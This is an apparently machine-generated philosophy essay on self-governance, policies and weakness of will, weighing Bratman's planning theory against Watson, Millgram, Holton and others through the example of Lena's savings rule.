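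Bratman also requires each of these policies to be reflexive, meaning that it supports its own effectiveness. Millgram compares this to a department that decides procedural questions by consensus and has a consensus in favour of doing so. Because Lena's policy about late-night enjoyment is reflexive, she doesn't need a second policy of following it. But the policy's authority can come only from its role in organising her life, not from its reflexivity, since a thoroughly bad resolution could also include an instruction to obey it.

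One problem with Frankfurt's later appeal to satisfaction is that a depressed person might count as satisfied with a desire merely because she had stopped resisting it. Bratman's account is less vulnerable to this problem. If Lena is too low to resist buying things at night, it doesn't follow that she has adopted a policy of counting her impulses as reasons. But she might be too low to reconsider an old policy that no longer suits her, so a milder version of the problem remains.

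A related worry is that the account is circular. It explains where Lena stands by saying that she treats some of her desires as reasons. But treating a desire as a reason sounds like taking its side, which is what the account was supposed to explain. Bratman's solution has two steps, neither of which assumes that she has taken the desire's side. He first describes the role a desire plays in deliberation when it sets an end. It leads a person to look for means to what she desires, compare options by how well they secure it and act on the result. A desire could play that role even in someone who felt alienated from it. He then says that Lena identifies with the desire when it plays this role as a result of her self-governing policy that it should.

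### Governing oneself over time

Bratman's earlier essays mostly concern what it is for a person to govern herself at a particular moment. In the essays collected in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), he also asks what it is to do so over months or years. One requirement is that she govern herself at the relevant times. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. For Bratman, this was successful self-management but not self-governance over time, because the ropes stopped him from governing himself while the sirens sang. Similarly, if Lena had asked her bank in September to block her card on weeknights, she would still have saved the money, but the block would have kept her from deciding for herself on Thursday.

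Governing oneself over time takes more than governing oneself at each moment. Suppose Sartre's young man decides to stay with his mother, then changes his mind and leaves to fight, though he has learned nothing new and still can't rank the two. Each decision rests on something he values, so he may govern himself both times. But Bratman thinks this switching, which he calls shuffling, makes him less self-governing over time than if he had stuck with his first choice.

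Changing one's mind for a good reason, by contrast, can leave a broader plan intact. Bratman describes a law student who plans to specialise in criminal law but sensibly switches to tort law. She still plans to earn a law degree, and sticking with criminal law would only have been stubborn. Likewise, if Lena learned that a cheaper course taught the same skills, she could switch courses and keep her larger plan.

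Why should continuity matter if a person could govern herself equally well at each moment without it? Bratman first considers arguing that the function of plans is to settle questions and keep them settled. He admits that this isn't conclusive, because a plan's function might be to keep things settled only while the person still thinks the case for it is strong, and Sartre's young man never thought the case for his plan was strong.

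Bratman's fuller argument compares one person at different times with two people who act together. When two friends paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly because the other intends it too. They fit their plans together, so that one doesn't buy green paint while the other buys white, and each relies on the other to continue. Something similar is true of Lena. In September she intended to pay for the course with money she would save later. In November, if she keeps to the plan, she saves to carry out her September decision and works out the details she had left open. Bratman describes this as acting "together" with oneself, though he doesn't mean there are literally two people.

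The comparison is only partial, because Lena's decision in September affects what she does in November but not the other way round. Bratman points out that the same is true of the generations who build a cathedral, and they still build it together. He rejects the different idea of a bargain between a person's earlier and later selves, since September's Lena won't be around in November to respond if the later Lena breaks it.

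Bratman adds that people who govern themselves over time usually care about doing so. This concern can give Lena something in favour of continuing with a plan beyond the reasons she had for making it. He thinks it is worth having in a way that a mere liking for consistency is not. Suppose her other concerns favour dropping the course by 5 to 4, and she gives a weight of 2 to governing her life over time. The balance becomes 6 to 5 in favour of continuing. If her other concerns favoured dropping it by 8 to 4, the extra weight wouldn't be enough. She could then give up the course and still govern herself at that moment, though her self-governance over time would suffer. (Bratman doesn't present the concern as a simple sum.)

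This addition might seem to let Lena gain a reason to do something foolish just by planning to do it, a problem philosophers call "bootstrapping". In *Planning, time, and self-governance*, his later replies to three critics, Bratman argues that his view need not have this result. Part of his answer is that the concern supports continuing with a plan only if everything that matters to her at the time, including the concern itself, would support continuing. So having made a plan can tip a close decision, but it can't by itself make a bad plan worth keeping.

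Even so, Bratman's view allows for a complete change of direction. He accepts Sartre's thought that a new project can sometimes make an old one a thing of the past. If Lena decided in November, for reasons that mattered to her, that she no longer wanted the career the course led to, her September plan would not bind her merely because she had made it first.

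## Whether a policy has authority without the values behind it

While Lena still thinks the course is worth saving for, Watson and Bratman can give much the same account of where she stands. They disagree about policies that a person keeps after she has stopped seeing any point in them. Suppose that in October Lena's employer agrees to pay the whole course fee. She already has an emergency fund and no other expensive plans, but she keeps setting aside $400 a month and still treats having to dip into her savings as a strong reason not to buy something. One afternoon in November, when Lena is calm, a friend asks what the money is for, and she can't think of anything. She would enjoy the console, and the only thing against buying it is her savings rule.

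### A habit with a history or a settled commitment

Watson can say that Lena adopted the rule because she thought the course was worth $400 a month. Now that she sees no value in saving, the rule is only a habit left over from that judgment. It resembles the reluctance of someone who recoils from divorce but sees no justification for staying married, a reluctance Watson groups with the appetites.

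*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) supports this answer with a theory that people's reasons to take the means to their ends come from whatever makes those ends worth pursuing, not from their intending them. In September, each transfer was a step towards the course, so Lena had reason to make it. In November, the same transfer isn't a step towards anything. Intentions still matter in this theory, because it is meant to avoid implying that people have reason to start on ends they don't intend to pursue. Lena has no reason to buy a book of piano exercises she will never open, however worthwhile the piano is.

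Bratman starts from the fact that a person's values leave many choices open, so that only a settled commitment makes one of them her own. Millgram lists Bratman's conditions for a policy to settle where a person stands, and none of them requires her to judge that what the policy favours is good. If the savings rule guides Lena's deliberation, supports its own role and conflicts with none of her other policies, it seems to settle where she stands even though she sees no worth in it.

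Bratman can avoid this result in many versions of the case. If Lena's policy was to save for the course, it no longer applies once her employer has paid. If it was to save in general, its function may now be to calm a fear of poverty she got from her parents. It would then fail his condition that a policy's content reflect what it actually does. Or she may have found that she likes having money in the bank. The policy would then have a new value behind it, and Watson would agree that it is hers. The two accounts give different answers only if the policy is general, has no hidden function and serves no value that she can name.

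### Whether a decision can create a reason

In *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001), John Broome imagines someone who has no reason for or against doing something and happens to decide to do it. If intentions are reasons, she now has a reason in favour and none against, so she ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that merely deciding could have this effect. He calls this the bootstrapping objection, in honour of Bratman, who raised it in his 1987 book.

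Lena's rule shows why the objection matters. Suppose the console would give her enjoyment worth 3, and nothing else counts for or against buying it. If having the rule were itself a reason with a weight of 4, she ought not to buy the console, and only her past resolution would make this so.

Bratman agrees that this would be absurd. He replies that a prior policy puts the burden of proof on the case for changing it, but adds no reason to follow it. A court similarly presumes a defendant innocent without counting the presumption as evidence. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, groups Bratman with Broome. Schroeder and Korsgaard think that intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means to it. Scanlon and Chang think an intention can give such a reason only when the person has sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options. Bratman and Broome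 reject both views because they allow bootstrapping.

Piller's *The Bootstrapping Objection* (2013) distinguishes several versions of the objection and argues that none shows that mental attitudes can't be reasons. One could also doubt that decisions made for no reason are a good guide to decisions in general, since most people decide after some thought, but this doesn't help the savings rule, because Lena's original reasons for it are gone.

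The burden of proof protects the rule only temporarily. In October, Lena might not know whether she would have to repay the fee if she changed jobs, and it would be sensible to keep saving until she found out. Once she knows the offer has no such conditions, she has met the burden. Bratman then has no more reason than Watson to say she should leave the money alone.

Broome thinks intentions bind people in a different way, by imposing a strict requirement of consistency. Someone who still intends to do something and fails to do it has lapsed, but she can give up the intention without a reason. Lena has lapsed if she orders the console while still intending to leave her savings alone, but not if she has decided to drop the rule. An assistant that accepted this view could ask her whether she still intends to follow the rule, and wouldn't need to ask her to justify the answer.

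### Policy worship

Critics of rule-utilitarianism, the theory that people should follow the rules with the best overall results, accuse its defenders of "rule worship". A rule against lying may have good results in general, but it is hard to see why someone who cares only about results should follow it when she knows that a particular lie would do good. Bratman thinks his early defence of planning faces the same difficulty. Limits on time and attention explain why Lena shouldn't reconsider every day whether to save, but not why she should follow her rule on Saturday, when she has already thought about it and ranked the console first.

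In his 2018 book, Bratman doubts that the early defence is adequate and supplements it with an appeal to self-governance. He also accepts that a person who sticks to a plan despite what she takes to be conclusive reason to abandon it is being stubborn and isn't governing herself at that moment. Since self-governance over time requires her to govern herself at the relevant moments, it can't consist in following a rule she now clearly rejects.

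However, Bratman thinks a policy can survive a slight preference for another option, because a person's concern to govern her life over time can tip a close decision. The decision about the savings rule isn't close. If Lena's enjoyment of the console is worth 6, leaving the money in the bank is worth 1 and this concern adds 2, the console comes out ahead, 6 to 3. On this point Bratman ends up close to Watson.

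Some philosophers doubt that self-governance over time can do even this much. *On self-governance over time* (2021) grants Bratman's argument about coherence at a single moment but questions whether it extends to stability over months or years. Nefsky and Tenenbaum discuss a related puzzle in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*. Someone decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and at noon she orders one. If she is only carrying out her morning decision, her earlier self can seem to be in charge. An obvious answer is that at noon she still thinks the burrito would make a good lunch. Lena can't give that answer about her savings rule, so the worry is serious in her case.

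In his review of Bratman's 2018 book, Millgram also doubts that most people care much about governing themselves. The popularity of romance novels and thrillers suggests to him that many would like to be swept away by passion or events. People also have children and work for capricious employers, though both make planning harder, and they use their phones to rearrange their days from minute to minute. Bratman says he is considering only people who do care about self-governance, but Millgram thinks this restriction leaves too much out. He argues that a battalion commander who bungles the planning of an operation is irrational even though someone else chose his mission, and that the explanation should be the same as for a person who bungles her own plans.

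### Coherence and the reason to govern oneself

Bratman thinks a person should keep her plans coherent because, if they are incoherent, there is no clear answer to where she stands, and so she can't govern herself. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, he claims that this normally gives her a reason for coherence in each particular case. So Lena has such a reason if she intends to save but doesn't intend to make the transfer she knows is necessary.

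This is a reason to avoid a combination of attitudes, which Lena can do either by making the transfer or by ceasing to intend to save. The proposal therefore does not support the savings rule in particular.

Kieran Setiya describes a smoker who can't change his intention to smoke, or his belief that to smoke he must intend to buy a pack. If he ought to be coherent, he can comply only by intending to buy cigarettes, so it seems that he ought to intend to buy them. Bratman answers that the reason for coherence exists only where self-governance is possible, and that a compulsion like the smoker's rules it out. By the same reasoning, if Lena were unable to stop saving, self-governance would give her no reason to make the next transfer. Brunero replies that an intention can be unalterable without being compulsive. Unknown to the smoker, someone might be ready to stop him from changing his mind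 if he tried. If he never tries, he seems to govern himself as well as anyone else.

Brunero's main objections concern the link between coherence and having a place where one stands. He imagines intending to propose changes to his department's graduate programme and knowing he must first circulate a draft, but he gets distracted and never forms the intention to write one. He is furious with himself, and his values, policies and higher-order desires all favour the changes. His plans are incoherent, yet it is clear where he stands. Bratman considers only the conflicting plans, and Brunero sees no good reason to ignore the rest of the person's psychology. Bratman's proposal therefore yields too few reasons for coherence, since it gives none in a case like this.

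Brunero also thinks the proposal yields too many reasons. Sally is deciding between becoming a philosopher, which she would find fulfilling, and earning more in Silicon Valley so she can give much of it to charity. She identifies with both aims and can't rank them. Frankfurt called ambivalence a disease of the will and thought it as irrational as holding contradictory beliefs, because it keeps people from pursuing their goals effectively. But rationality doesn't require the most effective means to every goal. Brunero isn't irrational for lobbying the faculty senate to change college policy, even if getting rid of a few administrators might be more effective. If Sally is being reasonable, it is odd to say that she has a weighty reason to stop being ambivalent. Bratman can't easily say that the reason is slight, because it has to be strong enough to explain why incoherence is a definite failing.

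Brunero thinks Bratman may be able to answer these objections. He suggests that self-governance may require people to act on their stand as well as have one, which would explain what is wrong in his example of the forgotten draft. Bratman might also find conditions under which the reason to take a stand applies to incoherence but not to ambivalence. Until Bratman does, an assistant shouldn't assume that it serves Lena by making her settle every question. If she half suspects that her savings rule is a relic and half likes having the money, it may be reasonable for her to leave the matter open for a while.

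### Estrangement from one's own policies

A person can follow a policy for years and still feel that it isn't hers. Millgram argues that nobody can take a policy seriously as her own unless she thinks it's a good idea, largely because she believes that what she treats as reasons under the policy really are reasons. At some universities, the honour code requires teachers to pretend that students don't cheat while a board considers a case. A teacher may let this pretence control everything he concludes about an essay, have no wish to change the arrangement, and still be sure that the student cheated.

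Bratman can say that the teacher goes along with the policy because his job requires it, which violates the condition that a person not hold a policy merely because doing so is expedient. But Millgram is more interested in policies that a person has adopted alone, such as Lena's savings rule, which no job requires her to follow. For Bratman, Lena is dissatisfied with the rule only if it conflicts with another of her self-governing policies. He has a good reason for this test, since a passing wish to be rid of a policy shouldn't deprive it of authority. But Lena may feel thoroughly alienated from the rule without having any policy that conflicts with it.

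Millgram suggests that one policy can undercut another without calling for a different action. For example, a policy of ignoring gossip undercuts a policy that someone picked up from gossip, even when both call for the same action. Similarly, Lena may have a policy of not letting old fears decide how she spends her money. It doesn't call for buying a console, but it undercuts a savings rule that she keeps out of fear. If Bratman added this kind of undercutting to his account, he could explain many cases of estrangement. But if Lena has no such policy and just sees no point in saving, Watson has the simpler explanation that she feels distant from the rule because she doesn't value what it protects.

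Millgram sees a deeper problem in Bratman's claim that policies settle what values leave open. If a person adopts a policy only because she needs some policy or other, she seems to hold it for expedience, which Bratman's condition excludes. A fair reply is that Bratman's driver, who chose arbitrarily between two highways to San Francisco, still has a good reason to be on the one she took, because it leads where she wants to go. Lena likewise has real reasons to pursue one of several worthwhile things once she commits herself to it, but she has no such reason to follow the savings rule now.

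Millgram also questions whether a policy speaks for someone just because it holds their life together. Covers hold books together, and police forces sometimes hold states together, without speaking for them. He describes someone who spends summer afternoons, year after year, working out how he would weigh requests for donations if he were rich. This fantasy policy connects the years of his life, and he might follow it if the money arrived, but it doesn't speak for him now. Bratman can answer that a daydream doesn't guide any actual deliberation. Lena's savings rule does guide her deliberation, so this answer leaves open whether guidance and continuity are enough when she no longer accepts the reason behind the rule.

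### Millgram's case against unity

Millgram's larger objection is that such policies don't unify a whole human life, and shouldn't. People become highly specialised in one role and then move to another, sometimes abruptly. A philosopher may become a journalist and later a media consultant. Bratman's account works well within each role, because a stable setting makes policies useful, but Millgram thinks policies don't usually connect one role to the next.

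He imagines a German-Jewish philosophy professor in the 1930s who has policies of following his doctoral supervisor's advice, ignoring outlandish rumours and keeping politics out of his career decisions. The supervisor tells him that times are bound to get better. The professor has to drop these policies to save himself, but none of them allows for being dropped. If he flees the country, he is plainly thinking for himself. Yet none of his policies guides that decision, so Bratman's account can't explain how it is fully his own.

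Bratman allows people to revise their policies, and a person could replace them one at a time while relying on the others. She might also have a policy of stopping to think in an emergency. Millgram answers that she can't write a policy for circumstances she hasn't foreseen, and may not recognise them as an emergency. This seems right, but it shows that Bratman's account is incomplete rather than mistaken, since he claims to describe only one form of self-governance.

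Millgram directs the same criticism at Watson, who holds that a person can reject some of her ends only from the standpoint of her other ends. But Watson can better explain the professor's escape. The professor presumably still values his life and his family's, and those values can justify dropping policies he made for an ordinary career. The criticism is stronger against Watson if boredom or frustration leads someone to leave a profession before she values anything else in its place.

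Lena's savings rule is a small example of the problem. Millgram observes that ideals often become outdated within the lifetimes of the people who hold them, and that an ideal rarely includes a way to recognise when this has happened. While someone is changing course, her old habits are much stronger than her new policy. She needs to be able to say "that's not my policy any more" even as she catches herself following it. On Bratman's account, the conflict between the two policies means neither settles where she stands. Millgram thinks this kind of dissatisfaction is often a good sign. If Lena says she has finished with the rule but transfers another $400 out of habit, an assistant would be wrong to treat the transfer as her real view.

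Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, adds that planning works only in some circumstances. Following Candace Vogler, he says it suits people who live among fairly predictable institutions and have enough money to absorb surprises. If a dentist's bill or a broken boiler wiped out Lena's savings every other month, her failure to keep to the rule would be weak evidence of where she stood. Other people guide their choices by how well things are going, which lets them find new goals when the old ones become irrelevant. But this makes them more vulnerable to addiction, because a drug can act directly on the feelings that guide them. Millgram concludes that there is no single ideal of agency against which to measure everyone.

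### De Mello Ribeiro's criticisms

De Mello Ribeiro argues that people can act autonomously without self-governing policies. Bratman could accept this, but it matters for Lena's savings rule. Suppose she drops the rule and judges each purchase on its merits for a few weeks. She now has no policy about the money, but it would be strange to say she governs herself less than when she followed a rule she saw no point in.

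De Mello Ribeiro also finds a tension between Bratman's idea that autonomy involves agency extended over time and his idea that it consists essentially in meeting demands of consistency, coherence and stability. One possible source is that people outgrow their commitments. If Lena's employer had never made the offer, she might have lost interest in the course gradually, without learning anything new about it. Giving it up could make good sense as part of her life, although the norm of stability seems to count against it. Bratman can reply that her changed concerns are themselves a reason to revise the plan, but then the plan's authority depends on what she now cares about, which is much closer to Watson's view.

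## When temptation changes the value judgement itself

If a plan's authority depends on what Lena cares about now, the plan can lose that authority whenever temptation changes what she cares about. Suppose, as in the original case, that nobody has offered to pay for the course and she is still saving for it. In one version of Thursday night, Lena thinks ordering the console is a mistake and orders it anyway. In another, she thinks it's a good idea. She has had a hard month, the enrolment date is a long way off, and $650 doesn't seem like much. On Wednesday she thought the course mattered more, and by Friday lunchtime she will think so again.

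Lena shows weakness against judgement if she thinks she is making a mistake, and undergoes a judgement shift if she briefly changes her mind. Watson's account explains weakness easily because her values conflict with her craving, but in a judgement shift the two seem to align. On his 1975 account of free action, Lena would then, oddly, act more freely the more thoroughly the craving changed her judgement. This is also a practical problem, because if an assistant asks her whether the console is the best use of her money, she will sincerely say yes.

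### Whether every lapse is a change of mind

Some philosophers have denied that weakness against judgement ever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) begins with Socrates, who says in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody continues on one course while believing that a better one is open to him. R. M. Hare defended a similar view in the 1950s. He thought that value judgements function to guide conduct, so anyone who sincerely accepts "I ought to save" also accepts a command to herself, "Let me save", and carries it out if she can. On this view, if Lena didn't close the shop's website, either the craving left her unable to, or she didn't really judge that she ought to save and was only reporting what other people would say she ought to do.

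If Hare were right, Watson's easy case would not exist, and every lapse that wasn't a compulsion would involve a missing or insincere judgement. J. L. Austin replied by describing a dinner at which he is tempted to take two portions of ice cream when there is one for each guest. He takes both, perhaps against his principles, but he doesn't lose control of himself or snatch at the dish. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote.

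Donald Davidson tried to explain how such cases are possible without giving up the link between judgement and action. He accepted that if a person judges one option better than another, she wants it more. He also accepted that if she wants it more and thinks she is free to choose either, she will choose it if she intentionally chooses either. Together, these principles seem to rule out weakness of will. But Davidson distinguished judging that saving is better *all things considered* from judging outright that it is better. Lena may see that her reasons, taken together, favour saving, and still not conclude outright that saving is better.

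On this theory, Lena doesn't judge outright that saving is better, whether she is weak or her judgement has shifted. But if she is weak, she will still admit on Thursday that her reasons favour saving, which she won't do if her judgement has shifted.

### Desires that colour a judgement

In 1975, Watson described a harder case, in which a desire may temporarily "color" a person's evaluations, so that she is inclined to call its object worthwhile when, and only when, she has the desire. He distinguished this from thinking that an activity is worthwhile when one is in the mood for it. Lena may think that gaming is a good way to spend an evening when she feels like it, and she would say so even at breakfast, when she doesn't. Her judgement about what to do when the mood comes is stable. A desire would be changing her judgement if she thought the console was worth delaying the course for, but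 only while she was looking at pictures of it.

Watson added that the cause may be the conditions in which a desire arises, such as drink or drugs, and that judgements made in these conditions may often be self-deceptive. He admitted that this makes it hard to identify a person's values. He defines values by what a person judges in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment. This seems to deal with the difficulty by excluding Thursday's judgement, but whether it succeeds depends on what makes a moment cool.

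A moment might count as cool if the person doesn't have the desire in question at the time. An observer could often check this without knowing anything about her values. But people without a desire aren't always good judges of its object, and a strong feeling may be the only sign of something important. The encyclopedia describes Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily, who has always thought it best to take a doctorate in chemistry. From time to time she reconsiders, discounts her growing sadness and restlessness, and concludes that she should carry on. But she has very good reasons to leave, because her talents don't suit a career in chemistry. If she quits on impulse, she does what she ought to do, even though it goes against her calm judgement. Lena's craving might likewise be the only sign that her savings plan has taken all the fun out of her week.

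Alternatively, a moment might count as cool if nothing distorts the person's judgement. Emily's moments of reflection might then not count, because she ignores evidence about herself. But this definition is close to circular. To find out what Lena values, an assistant would need to know which of her judgements temptation had distorted, which was the original question.

Watson's remarks suggest a better test, which relies on the person's own opinion of her different states, so nobody else has to decide when she is thinking clearly. He says that someone whose desires have coloured her judgement is likely, in a cool moment, to regret it and to think she should guard against such desires. But Lena may disapprove of each state of mind when she is in the other. On Friday she may regret having been so easily impressed by an advertisement, but on Thursday she may think she was joyless in September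 and resolve to guard against her frugal moods.

Watson sides with the calm judgement. This is sensible as a rule of evidence, because calm people usually consider more and change their minds less. But it doesn't explain why Lena's calm judgement should represent her and her excited one shouldn't. To that extent, Watson's definition assumes what it needs to show. Bratman's work on temptation offers an explanation based on how her attitudes at different times fit together.

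### The second glass of wine

The main example in Bratman's 2005 essay on personal rules is a person who values both a pleasant dinner and working afterwards. One glass of wine suits both aims, but a second, though very nice, would spoil the work, so she ranks dinners with one glass above dinners with two. In the middle of dinner, though, she often comes to value having two glasses "just this once". She knows this will happen, so she considers a policy of having one glass. Bratman asks whether she can rationally follow that policy when the second glass is in front of her and she ranks it higher.

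Her preferences at dinner are consistent. Suppose that when she is calm, she values an evening with one glass at 10 and an evening with two at 8. Thirty evenings with one glass are then worth 300, and thirty with two are worth 240. At dinner, she values having two glasses tonight at 11, but she still values each of the other evenings at 10 if she keeps to one glass. Having two glasses tonight and one on every other night now comes to 11 + 29 × 10 = 301, slightly more than the 300 for having one every night. But she can reason the same way every night, and if she does, she will end up having two glasses every night, the pattern she ranks lower.

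Bratman is asking about instrumental rationality, by which he means rationality relative to the person's current values, policies and cares, whether or not these track anything really good. She should refuse the second glass relative to her policy, but drink it relative to her ranking at dinner. Bratman asks why the ranking at the time of action should settle the matter, as people commonly assume it does.

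Bratman's answer appeals to agential authority. A person's rankings usually settle what it is rational for her to do because they usually show where she stands. In this case her ranking doesn't settle it, because her preference for a second glass concerns only tonight and her one-glass policy has a stronger claim to represent where she stands. It may therefore be rational for her to follow the policy.

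This argument seems to rule out too many exceptions. Suppose an old friend is visiting for the first time in ten years, and the diner decides to have a second glass and forget about work. Her preference concerns this evening only, but it may reflect what is special about the evening. Bratman could reply that her other long-standing commitments, such as those to her friends, support the exception. The ordinary tempted diner has no such support, because tonight differs from other nights only in that tonight's wine is on the table. That is a good reply, but it makes the test whether anything more lasting supports the preference, not whether the preference concerns a single occasion.

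Even with the bottle in front of her, the diner still values the one-glass pattern more than the two-glass pattern, whereas Lena saw no point in the savings rule she kept. So Watson could agree that the diner's policy speaks for her, because her judgement about dinners in general still supports it. He and Bratman would disagree if temptation changed the general judgement too. Late on Thursday, Lena might think that having fun matters more than gaining qualifications, this year and every year. None of her present judgements would then support her rule about weeknights. Bratman's argument could still favour the rule because it helps organise her life, but it would again face the objection that a policy can do that without speaking for the person who holds it.

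### Bratman's appeal to regret

Bratman's other argument starts from the usefulness of stable plans, and can be stated as a rule with three steps:

1. A person who reconsiders a policy should presume in its favour, unless she distrusts the way she formed it.
2. If she now ranks some particular alternative strictly higher, this normally defeats the presumption.
3. But if she knows that she would later regret acting on her present ranking, and would be glad to have kept to the policy, the ranking may fail to defeat the presumption, and it can be rational for her to keep to the policy.

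The second step is meant to avoid policy worship, and the third makes an exception for temptation. The diner ranks drinking the second glass above refusing it, but she knows that at eleven o'clock she will regret losing an evening's work if she drinks it and be glad if she refuses.

Bratman thinks a planning agent expects to be there later and normally identifies with how she will see things then. If the diner knows she will regret the second glass and reject her present ranking, that knowledge can therefore "delegitimize" the ranking, however high it places the glass. Regret differs in this way from an unpleasant consequence like a headache, which she could include in her ranking and still rank the second glass higher.

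The rule gives sensible results in a case where keeping to a plan would be pointless. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a fortune for forming the intention to drink a toxin that will make the drinker ill for a day. If he forms the intention, he will receive the money before the time comes to drink. By then, drinking the toxin would only harm him. He ranks abstaining above drinking and won't regret abstaining later, so the rule lets him abandon the plan.

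### When regret is a poor guide

To follow the rule, a tempted person has to predict her own regret, and she may do it badly. People who have just eaten a huge dinner say they will skip breakfast, then wake up hungry and eat it. When they are very hungry, they order more than they can finish. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) discusses such failures, which George Loewenstein calls the "intrapersonal empathy gap". On Thursday night, Lena has to predict from an excited state how she will feel in a calm one, as a hungry diner does when ordering. She may expect no regret, and under the rule she would then follow her present ranking. The rule would therefore help least when temptation was strongest.

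Even if Lena predicts her regret correctly, it may be misguided, because regret is another judgement or feeling and can be as wrong as the one it is meant to correct. If the shop cuts the price by $200 on Friday, she may be very sorry that she ordered on Thursday, but the price cut has no bearing on whether she should have kept her rule. Her guilt about shopping at night may come from her parents. Emily might spend years regretting that she left her doctorate, even if leaving was the right decision.

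Others can also cause regret. An assistant could make Lena sorry by greeting her on Friday with a chart of her lost savings, and if it mentioned the chart on Thursday, she would be right to expect that regret. The shop could make her expect to regret not buying by telling her that only one console was left. In either case, the rule would give weight to a feeling that someone had arranged for their own purposes.

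The policy itself can produce regret too. If Lena would regret only having broken her rule on Friday, then by adopting the rule she would have created the regret that supports keeping it, which looks like a form of bootstrapping. Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), points out that regret over an option one didn't choose feels very different from the regret, shame or guilt of abandoning a resolution. Bratman's rule would be safer if it counted only regret about what the person had lost. The diner's regret would still count, because she would have lost an evening's work.

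Sometimes people expect to have regrets whatever they do. If Lena wants the console to play with her brother, who has moved abroad, she may be sorry to delay the course and equally sorry to miss those evenings. The third step requires that she would be glad if she kept to the policy, as well as sorry if she didn't. She wouldn't be glad, so her present ranking wins. That seems acceptable when the regrets are about equal. But if she would be slightly wistful about the evenings and miserable for months about the course, it seems wrong for the policy to give her no protection. Bratman could let her compare the two regrets, but then they would look more like ordinary pros and cons.

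The result also depends on when Lena looks back, and the essay says only that the regret comes "later". She might be sorry on Friday, pleased at Christmas and sorry again when enrolment opens. Or she might drop the course, make new friends online, and within a year no longer understand why she had wanted to study. If she correctly foresaw this, the rule wouldn't protect her plan. Perhaps it shouldn't, since people change, but a drug could also remove someone's regrets by removing her interest in everything else.

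These problems suggest that expected regret is best treated as evidence. Lena's regret on Friday would be a good sign that Thursday's judgement was of the temporary kind Watson described, but it wouldn't be what made that judgement a poor guide to where she stands. Understood this way, the regret condition serves much the same purpose as Watson's cool moment. It has the advantage of concerning the moments when Lena will have to live with her choice, which gives her a reason to care about those moments even if she will be no wiser then than she is now.

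### Resolutions and over-ready revision

Holton, by contrast, thinks that what people usually call weakness of will isn't acting against one's judgement. He imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but cheerfully admits that he has never intended to. Holton would call this man inconsistent, and perhaps blameworthy, but not weak-willed. The man would be weak-willed if he had repeatedly vowed to give up meat and then given in to every steak.

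For Holton, a resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to defeat contrary inclinations she expects to have. If Lena intends to eat at one restaurant and changes to another on a whim, she is merely fickle. Her rule about weeknights looks like a resolution, because she made it with late-night shopping in mind. In his later book, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton defines weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the very inclinations it was meant to defeat. Some revisions are reasonable. Someone who resolved to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, would be stubborn to continue when he became desperately thirsty.

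This account applies to shifts in judgement more easily than Watson's does. Lena's judgement and her desire may agree on Thursday night, but she is still weak-willed if she drops her rule too readily because of the kind of craving it was meant to guard against. Holton later admitted he had gone too far in equating the ordinary notion of weakness of will with over-ready revision. *What in the world is weakness of will?*, which he wrote with Joshua May, calls the claim rash and allows that the two ideas typically go together. The admission is about what the phrase means, so it doesn't affect how useful resolutions are.

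Alison McIntyre compares people who break their resolutions knowingly with people who first persuade themselves that they should. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if acting against one's judgement were always the more serious failure of rationality, a person about to give in would have an incentive to change her judgement first. McIntyre thinks it is usually better to give in while staying clear-headed about one's reasons than to talk oneself into it. If Lena orders the console and says "I shouldn't be doing this", she at least knows what she has to put right on Friday.

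Holton argues that someone who wants to keep a resolution after her judgement has begun to shift should avoid reopening the question. He distinguishes reconsidering a resolution, which means suspending it while one thinks again, from rehearsing it, which means reminding oneself of it and perhaps of the reasons for it. He compares suspending a resolution under strong temptation to taking the bolts off a sluice just to feel the force of the water. A resolution gives a person a reason not to reconsider when the prompting comes from the desires it was meant to defeat. If she does reconsider, the fact that she made the resolution is only one consideration among many, and may not be enough to make her keep it.

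Holton's approach therefore protects the diner earlier than Bratman's rule, which applies after she has thought again and ranked the second glass higher. But a person who never reopens a question under temptation can't learn anything from the temptation, and Emily might never leave chemistry. For an assistant, the difference between rehearsal and reconsideration depends partly on wording. "You set a limit of $100 for weeknights" reminds Lena of her rule, whereas "Do you still think the course is worth it?" prompts her to judge the question again in the state of mind she wanted to guard against.

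*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) disagrees with Holton about what happens once a person has reconsidered. It suggests that perhaps she still shouldn't act on her tempted judgement, because she knows that her resolute self disagrees with it. A person should become less confident in her answer when she finds that an equally well-informed colleague has reached a different one, and Lena's September self may be such a colleague. This argument is promising, but it also applies to her September judgement. Unless there is an independent reason to think that Lena judges worse on Thursday nights, she should have doubted that judgement too, if she knew then what she would think in November. Her experience of previous Thursdays may supply that reason.

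In the book, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, for example Lena's intention not to buy the console and her second-order intention not to let contrary inclinations deflect her from it. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that the second-order intention is as open to temptation as the intention it protects. The objection resembles Watson's complaint that a desire about desires is just one more competing desire. A craving that leads Lena to see tonight as an exception to her spending rule can presumably also lead her to see it as an exception to her rule about exceptions.

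Holton's 2003 paper relied instead on willpower, which he thought worked like a muscle that tires with use and grows stronger with exercise. He cited experiments in which people who had made themselves eat radishes while chocolate was available later gave up sooner on puzzles. He warned that the work was recent and open to other interpretations. Researchers have since increasingly questioned this "ego depletion" model, and some philosophers now describe self-control as a set of skills that need not take effort. The case for not reopening the question doesn't depend on willpower working like a muscle, since Lena could also keep her resolution by shutting her laptop.

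### What experiments show about tempted judgement

In a passage of his book that Liberman quotes, Holton makes the empirical claim that "temptation normally induces judgment shift". If he is right, people who give in to temptation less often act against their judgement than change it, and asking them what they think best will often fail when it is most needed. The claim is hard to test because most experiments on temptation record what people choose, not what they judge best.

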